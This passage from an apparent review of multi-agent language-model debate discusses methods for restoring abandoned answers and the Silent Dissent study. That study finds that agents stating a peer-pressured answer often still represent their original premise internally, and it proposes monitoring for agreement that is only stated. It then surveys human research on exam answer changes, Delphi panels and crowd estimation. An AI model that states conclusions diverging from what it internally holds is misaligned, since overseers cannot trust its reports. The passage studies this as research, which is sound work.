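| Version | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 43.9% | 47.0% | 48.9% |
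| With chosen image resolutions | 44.7% | 48.3% | 49.6% |
| With a better threshold for choosing them | 45.1% | 48.9% | 50.5% |
| With restored answers as well | 45.4% | 50.2% | 51.4% |

Restoring answers added 0.3, 1.3 and 0.9 points. Over 3,000 questions per model, that is about 9, 39 and 27 more right answers.

The result also depends heavily on the multiplier of 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues tried five values with the Qwen model.

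| Multiplier | Accuracy | Points gained or lost by restoring answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 42.2% | −6.7 |
| 0.25 | 43.3% | −5.6 |
| 0.50 | 50.2% | +1.3 |
| 0.75 | 47.2% | −1.7 |
| 1.00 | 45.3% | −3.6 |

Of the five multipliers tested, only the adopted one beat the 48.9% that the system reached without restoring answers, and three did worse than ordinary debate. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to low multipliers responding to ordinary fluctuation and high ones missing real losses of certainty. But with three rounds, the multiplier matters only for agents whose certainty in the last round was between its values in the other two. If the certainty values were evenly spread, lowering the multiplier from 0.5 to 0.1 would change the decision for only about 6% of agents, which makes the eight-point loss hard to explain.

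Restoring answers helps when harmful changes outnumber corrective ones among the agents whose certainty fell. The results of the component tests include only accuracy, so they do not show whether this happened. The certainty measure is also an imperfect guide to an agent's confidence in its answer, because it covers the wording of the whole response. An agent may write less predictable sentences when it discusses its peers' objections, even if it does not doubt its conclusion. It may also state a familiar mistake in very predictable wording.

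### What agents represent after giving in

When an agent gives up an answer under pressure, some of the reasoning that led to it may remain inside the model. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested this with questions that require an unstated intermediate fact. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model must identify Spain before it can answer Madrid. After the agent had answered correctly alone, scripted peers unanimously gave a wrong answer such as Rome. Nobody in the conversation mentioned Spain, so any sign of Spain inside the model had to come from its own processing.

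At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Ni and Zou read these numbers at the moment the agent began its second answer. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words the model is disposed to produce, based on how small changes at a given layer usually affect its later output. A simpler tool, the logit lens, treats the numbers as if they came from the last layer.

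The table covers agents that gave in to three peers. The score is the share of readings in which the original intermediate fact ranked among the top 100 words or word pieces in a vocabulary of at least 128,000, minus the same share for an unrelated control. A score of 0 means the fact ranked in the top 100 no more often than the control. Ni and Zou fixed the layers and hypotheses for each model before collecting its test data. They later repeated the test with the agent's first answer hidden from it.

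| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Three of the four models still represented the original fact at a level clearly above the control while stating the peers' answer. All four did so when they could not see their own first answer, so they must have worked the fact out again from the question. The logit lens scored at most 0.06 on agents that adopted the peers' answer with their own first answer visible.

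The effect is strong in one model and modest in the others. On the same questions, Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in scored 89% as high as they did when their peers agreed with them. The figure was 52% for Qwen3.6-27B, 28% for Gemma and 6% for Llama. When Ni and Zou required the fact to rank in the top 10 instead of the top 100, the score for agents that gave in fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other three models.

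Ni and Zou also tested whether the retained fact could still affect the answer, by pushing the model's internal state towards that fact. This made the original answer the most likely one for 41% of the Qwen3.5-4B agents that had given in, compared with 8% for a push towards an unrelated fact. For Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%. The push had no effect in Gemma or Llama. They chose the strength of the push after seeing the results, so these figures are exploratory.

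An agent that changes its stated answer may therefore not have discarded the premise behind its earlier one, and a score that subtracts points for the change may be penalising a statement made under pressure. But the experiment doesn't show that the agent still believed the premise. It also can't show how often abandoned answers are wrong, because Ni and Zou included only agents that started out right. A model might well retain a wrong premise in the same way. On average, the agents that gave in also represented an intermediate fact associated with the peers' answer, such as a city in the country the peers named, although the evidence for this was negligible in Llama. The capital-city questions did not show this effect, but only 14 agents gave in on them.

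A missing original fact is even harder to interpret. When a coordinator told agents to report a particular answer whatever they believed, the score was 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and almost zero for the other models. An agent that knows what it must say may not work out its own answer.

### Voting on unstated answers

If agents retain correct answers that they no longer state, a vote over the retained answers might be more accurate than a vote over the stated ones. Ni and Zou tried this in free debates among three copies of each model, on up to 400 factual questions. Each agent's latent vote was the candidate answer that ranked highest in the chosen layers. The table gives accuracy after the first exchange.

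| Model | Stated answers | Latent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76% | 71% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 78% | 70% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 81% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 69% |

The stated answers were at least as accurate as the latent ones in all four models, and remained so in the next two rounds for three of them. An answer found inside a model can still be wrong, so a vote over latent answers faces much the same difficulty as a vote over stated ones.

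Qwen3.6-27B was the exception. The accuracy of its stated vote fell from 78% to 30% in the second round and recovered only to 44% in the third, while its latent vote stayed between 66% and 69%. Of the 648 agents that were right after the first exchange, 414 switched to an answer that no peer had given in that round and only 2 adopted a peer's answer, so conformity cannot explain the drop. Ni and Zou found that degenerate text in the new answers did not account for it either, and it remains unexplained.

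These debates are a very bad case for a rule that scores answer changes. Almost two thirds of the agents with the right answer abandoned it, and the rule would have counted each change against that answer. Information about peer pressure would not have helped, because the agents were not following their peers. Keeping the vote from the first exchange would have given the right answer 78% of the time.

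### What each method requires

Minority Sentinel reads only what the agents write, so it works with models whose internals are closed. Its main drawback is that it needs labelled data. He and colleagues needed 1,754 questions with known answers to obtain 175 examples in which the dissenter was right. The best threshold also differed between benchmarks, so someone with a new kind of question would need new labelled splits to set it. The GPT-4o assessments require another model call for each split, though the gain was still 1.43 points without them.

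DREAM needs the probability of every token in a response, which not every commercial service provides. It doesn't require training a classifier, and Nguyen and colleagues used the same multiplier on all benchmarks. But four of the five multipliers they tried made the Qwen model less accurate than leaving the answers alone, so a cautious user would still want to check the multiplier on labelled questions.

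The method in *Silent Dissent* needs full access to the model and a Jacobian lens fitted to it. It also needs questions whose intermediate fact the experimenter knows in advance, and labelled examples for choosing which layers to read. Ni and Zou suggest using it to monitor debates for agreement that is only stated, since a group may look unanimous while some members still represent the premise of another answer.

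## Studies of people who change their answers

Psychologists were counting answer changes long before debates between language models existed. They have studied students revising their answers alone, experts revising after anonymous feedback, and crowds re-estimating a number after seeing other people's estimates.

### Changes on multiple-choice exams

Benjamin, Cavell and Shallenberger reviewed 33 studies in 1984, and according to an article from NYU Stern, none found that test takers did worse because they changed answers. Yet about 75% of students think it is a mistake to change an answer on a multiple-choice exam, according to PsyBlog's *Multiple-Choice Tests*, which also mentions a survey in which 55% of instructors agreed and only 16% thought changing would raise scores.

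Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005), in *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy*, used eraser marks on psychology students' exams to count answer changes. About 51% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong, and 23% from one wrong answer to another. The original answer was wrong in about three-quarters of the changes, but the new answer was right in only about half.

Kruger and colleagues attribute the popular belief in sticking with a first answer to regret. Students reproach themselves more for switching away from a right answer than for keeping a wrong one, so they remember the bad switches better. The resulting reluctance to switch may well make a change better evidence that the first answer was wrong, since a student who expects to regret a switch presumably wants a good reason before making one.

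### How students choose what to change

In *Does it pay to change answers on objective tests?*, Brittin and Mistry (1988) found that students in a university nutrition course changed only 4% of their answers. Changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong by three to one.

Suppose a class gives 1,000 answers, 750 of them initially right, and changes 40, with 20 going from wrong to right, 10 from right to wrong and 10 from one wrong answer to another. These are roughly the proportions in the eraser-mark count. The students have abandoned 30 of their 250 wrong answers (12%) and 10 of their 750 right ones (1.3%), so they were 9 times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one. This likelihood ratio was 1.9 when GPT-4o had to reconsider all its answers alone. The students' ratio depends on how many initial answers we assume were right, but it would still be 4.5 if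 only 60% were.

The students' changes are good evidence because the students chose which answers to change. They changed answers they doubted, or ones they realized were wrong after a second reading or a later question. If a teacher had made them replace 40 more answers, picked at random from the 960 they had left unchanged, about 31 of those 40 original answers would have been right.

The count therefore doesn't show that students should change more answers. It also leaves out the answers that students doubted but kept, which are the ones the popular advice is about. If most of those were right, students may already be changing about as many answers as they should.

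In two classes of dental hygiene students, the top third changed the fewest answers, so a count of all changes mostly describes the other students. Van der Linden, Jeon and Ferrara (2011) fitted a statistical model that allowed for ability and concluded that test takers should keep their initial responses. They later published an erratum because the data were flawed and the model would not converge on the corrected data. Their study therefore does not support the claim that the benefit of changing answers disappears once ability is held constant. Bridgeman (2012) compared students' scores before and after their changes in the same data set and found that the great majority had gained, but this count does not show whether students of every ability did.

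### Experts who hold out

In the Delphi method, a panel of experts makes estimates, reads anonymous feedback about the panel's answers, and makes new estimates. According to *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), anonymity should reduce social pressure, while repetition lets people change their minds. The organiser usually takes the average of the last round as the group's judgment (Rowe and Wright, 2001, *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*). Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, reports an extensive set of experiments that the RAND Corporation ran on the method in 1968.

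One explanation of how the method could improve a forecast is that people who know more keep their answers and people who know less change theirs. Suppose five panellists estimate a quantity whose true value is 50, and answer 20, 30, 40, 50 and 55. Their average is 39, and the organiser tells them their median, which is 40. If the two lowest panellists move up to 40 and the others stay, the average rises to 45. If the two highest move down to 40 instead, the average falls to 34. The feedback is the same in both cases, so whether it helps depends on who moves.

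The example also shows a limit of the explanation, since the median is 40 before and after the second round, whichever pair moves. An organiser who reports medians gains nothing from the hold-outs' knowledge unless some panellists move past the median, perhaps because the feedback included a good argument.

Rowe (1996) asked groups to forecast economic and political events, gave them different kinds of feedback or none, and examined how they changed their forecasts. Rowe also recorded each forecaster's confidence, self-rated expertise and preferred outcome. The forecasters who were most accurate in the first round changed their forecasts less than the others, as the explanation predicts. However, an organiser cannot observe accuracy at the time and has to infer it from how panellists change their forecasts or from what they say about themselves.

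Panellists may also keep their answers for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005), in *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures*, considered majority influence alongside expertise and confidence. Majority influence matters if panellists who keep their answers are given extra credit. Suppose seven panellists answer A, three answer B, and two of the three then switch to A because most people chose it. Counting only those who kept their answers turns a lead of 7 to 3 into one of 7 to 1, although nobody has contributed new evidence.

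Interests can have a similar effect. In a Delphi exercise on agricultural and forestry policy reforms, some panellists changed their opinions in response to the majority's position, and those who represented interest groups held to their opinions more persistently than the others. The representatives may have known more about the policies, but they also had more reason not to give way.

Stated confidence is also an unreliable way to tell the two kinds of hold-out apart. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright reviewed research in social psychology and warned that a panellist's confidence may reflect status rather than expertise. They also concluded that pressure towards consensus remains even when the panel is anonymous.

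Delphi panellists sometimes change their scores for reasons that have little to do with pressure. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (2020) identifies time to reflect as an important reason participants changed their scores, along with seeing others' scores. A panellist who changes a score may simply have thought again, as a student does in an exam.

### When a crowd's estimates converge

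Experiments on numerical estimates show answer changes in more detail, because a person can move part of the way towards other people's estimates. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 people in 12 groups of 12 six questions about Switzerland, including the length of its border with Italy and the number of assaults the authorities had registered in 2006. Each person estimated each answer five times. Between estimates, they saw either everyone's estimates, only the group's mean, or nothing.

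Lorenz and colleagues found that when people saw others' estimates, their answers became more alike and their confidence grew, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate. The true value also tended to end up near the edge of the range of estimates.

Farrell re-analysed the data in the same year and found that individuals had in fact become more accurate. The two findings are compatible, because of an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

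(group average − truth)² = average of (each estimate − truth)² − variance of the estimates

If the estimates become more alike and the group average stays equally far from the truth, the average individual error must fall by the same amount as the variance.

Suppose three people estimate 40, 60 and 80, and the truth is 70. The group average is 60, so its squared error is 100. The average squared error of the individuals is about 367, and the variance of their estimates is about 267. If everyone moves to 60, the variance falls to zero and the average squared error of the individuals falls to 100. The individuals are now more accurate on average, but the group average is no closer to the truth, which now lies outside the range of estimates.

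All the improvement in this example comes from the person who began at 40. The person who began at 80 is 10 away from the truth both before and after. All three answers are the same in the last round, so an observer cannot use them to tell who is informed. The first-round answers differ, and the movement between rounds may help show which of them to trust.

### Finding informed people by their resistance

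Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, used the same Swiss data to pick out people who had resisted their group. They worked with logarithms, because estimates of large quantities tend to differ by multiples. For each person they calculated a social weight:

*w* = (log second estimate − log first estimate) / (log group estimate − log first estimate)

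The group estimate is the geometric mean (the average taken on the logarithmic scale) if people saw all the answers, and the ordinary mean if they saw only that mean. Someone who estimates 600 km and then learns that the group's figure is 300 km has a weight of 0 if they stay at 600, 1 if they move to 300, and 0.5 if they move to 424, which is halfway on the logarithmic scale. A single weight of 0.53 fitted the crowd as a whole well, but individual weights differed widely, with many close to 0 and many close to 1.

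Madirolas and de Polavieja then removed people one at a time, starting with those who moved most relative to the gap, and took the geometric mean of the remaining people's *first* estimates. They compared each remaining subgroup with random subgroups of the same size. They kept only the subgroups whose mean differed significantly from the whole crowd's and whose members all had weights between −0.5 and 0.5. The final estimate averages the means of these subgroups, giving more influence to the more significant ones. It uses no information about the right answer or about how well anyone did on other questions, and it does not average in the estimates people moved to.

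A second version clusters people with similar estimates and weights, and takes the centre of the low-weight cluster. The table gives results for the four questions on which one of the versions found a distinct group of resisters.

| Question about Switzerland | True value | Whole crowd | Resisters | Low-weight cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border with Italy, in km | 734 | 302 | 714 | 422–512 |
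| Rapes registered in 2006 | 639 | 257 | 624 | not suitable |
| Assaults registered in 2006 | 9,272 | 3,685 | 6,170 | 3,881–7,699 |
| People per square kilometre | 184 | 115 | none found | 171–177 |

The ranges come from different clustering settings, and the figure for assaults is 6,654 in the paper's text but 6,170 in its table. The crowd's error fell from 59% to under 3% on the border question and from 60% to about 2% on the first crime question. Resisters made up roughly a quarter of the crowd in the first version and a tenth in the second.

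Madirolas and de Polavieja suggest that people solved the problems in different ways. A straight line between the two countries is 288 km long, and the people who yielded most to the group's estimate on the border question had themselves estimated about 216 km on average. People who pictured the border's winding shape would have given higher figures and doubted a much lower group estimate, near the length of a straight line, even if they were unsure of their own.

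This may explain why Madirolas and de Polavieja improved the estimates when they selected people by resistance but not when they selected them by stated confidence. Confidence accounted for only 3% of the variation in social weight, and most resisters had rated their confidence as low.

### Why the resisters may have been lucky

The method found no distinct group of resisters on two of the six questions, those about murders and Zurich's population growth. Its first version also found none on population density, so it succeeded on three questions. Madirolas and de Polavieja had designed the method by exploring the data from one of those three, the border question. On the other five questions, the first version succeeded on two and the version with clustering added succeeded on three, all in a single experiment. Checking many possible cut-offs also gives the method many chances to find a difference.

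A more serious worry is that the crowd's estimate was 38% to 60% too low on all four questions in the table. *Crowd control*, which studied estimates of large quantities, found that people give other people's estimates more weight when these are higher than their own than when they are lower. Someone with a high estimate will therefore tend to resist a lower crowd estimate, whatever that person knows. The people who resist will tend to be closer to the truth if the crowd is too low, but on a question where the crowd is too high, they would have some of the worst estimates.

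The different-procedures explanation could still be right about the border, since the two explanations are compatible. Separating them would require questions on which crowds overestimate. If the resisters were also more accurate on those questions, and so gave lower figures than the crowd, the habit that *Crowd control* describes could not be the cause.

The weight is also unreliable for people who already agree with their group. Suppose a person estimates 310 km, the group's figure is 302 km, and the person revises to 320 km. The estimate has moved by only 3%, but the weight is about −1.2 because the gap to the group was even smaller. The method counts this as a large change and removes the person.

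### Whether accurate people revise less

The method works only if people with better first estimates change them less. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested this in a much larger experiment, reported in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate things like the number of sweets in a jar or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Everyone estimated alone and then revised twice. In 13 groups of 40, each person saw the average answer of four others before each revision. In another 13 groups, one central person was linked to everyone else, and the rest saw only that person's answers. Eight control groups revised without seeing anyone else's answers.

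People with larger errors made larger revisions. Much of this could happen without their knowing anything about the answer, because someone far from the truth is often far from other people too and has more room to move towards them. Becker and colleagues therefore controlled for the distance between a person's first estimate and the average of the estimates they saw. With this control, the correlation between error and revision was 0.25. The average correlation was positive in all 13 groups where everyone had the same number of links, ranging from 0.06 to 0.47.

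A correlation of 0.25 is useful in a crowd but a weak guide to individuals. If error and revision followed a normal distribution, then of two people equally far from their peers, the one who revised less would be more accurate about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was stronger for the second revision (0.37) than for the first (0.13).

Even a weak tendency for more accurate people to revise less can improve a group's average. Suppose the truth is 100, one person estimates 100 and the other 40. If each moves halfway to the other, both end at 70, their original average. If the accurate person moves only a quarter of the way and the other moves three quarters, both end at 85. The average improves because the better first estimate gets more weight, even though nobody chose to weight it that way.

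The table shows results for the groups with equal links and the control groups. Errors are in standard deviations of the first estimates.

| Measure | Equal links, before | Equal links, after | Alone, before | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual error | 0.99 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Error of the group's average | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Spread of estimates | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

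People who revised alone hardly improved, so nearly all of the individual improvement came from seeing other people's answers. The average answer also became more accurate in 12 of the 13 groups, which contradicts Lorenz and colleagues' finding that influence brings no collective benefit. Becker and colleagues explain the earlier result by saying that the experiment was too small to detect a modest gain.

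The gain depended on no one having too much influence. In the groups with a central person, the error of the average fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when that person's estimate pulled the group towards the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it pulled the group away. Everyone else was moving towards one person's answer, so the direction of movement mainly reflected that answer.

An observer also can't identify the informed people on one question and then follow them on others. Errors on one type of question were almost unrelated to errors on another, with average correlations of 0.04 for counts and 0.03 for percentages. In the Swiss data, too, only one pair of the four questions shared significantly more resisters than expected by chance. Resistance seems to be evidence about a person's answer to a particular question, and much weaker evidence about the person.

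### Estimates that improve for other reasons

People can move towards the truth without recognising a better answer. In the Swiss experiment, people who saw their group's ordinary mean raised their estimates, while people who saw all the individual estimates did not shift on average. A few very high guesses pull an ordinary mean well above the typical guess. If the typical guess is too low, as it often was there, showing people the mean will move them towards the truth even if everyone gives it the same weight.

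Becker and colleagues added the percentage questions to reduce this problem, because estimates capped at 100% do not have the same long upper tail. In a later experiment on financial forecasts, groups seemed to converge on the average of their independent estimates and showed no clear collective improvement, though any gain may have been too small to detect.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, re-analysed four experiments with 2,885 people to find out why such results disagree. They concluded that the effect of social influence depends on both how the first estimates are distributed and how centralised the group is. The same network structure can therefore help a crowd on one question and harm it on another.

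### When most people share the mistake

Resistance to changing an answer works better as a sign of accuracy when the answers are estimates. Even when a crowd guesses too low, some of its members guess higher, and moving partway towards better guesses reduces the error. A multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, so it can't be partly improved. Koriat (2012) found that on two-option questions, confidence is associated with accuracy only when most people answer correctly. When most people are wrong, those who choose the common wrong answer tend to be more confident than those who answer correctly. If confident people are also slower to change their answers, resistance will favour the wrong answer too.

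*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes an experiment similar to a multi-round debate. People answered logical and factual multiple-choice questions, saw a summary of the group's answers and could then revise their own, as in a Delphi panel. Confident wrong answers were common even though participants had an incentive to admit when they did not know, and social influence made such answers more common.

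Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, showed 59 participants a peer's opinion and confidence on 15 factual questions to study what makes people change their answers. They used the results to model larger groups, in which opinions gathered around either a very confident individual or a large enough number of people who agreed. Either can be wrong, so the answer people move to may reflect only initial confidence or numbers.

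The exam studies give the best support for treating a change of answer as evidence against the abandoned one, because students decide for themselves when to reconsider. They do not address whether a minority in a group is right; the evidence on that comes from studies of people who keep their answers while others try to change them. The only method here that identified an informed minority used the first estimates of people who resisted changing and discarded everyone's revisions. It worked with numerical estimates, on some of the questions in one experiment, and none of these studies shows that it would work on multiple-choice questions that mislead most people.
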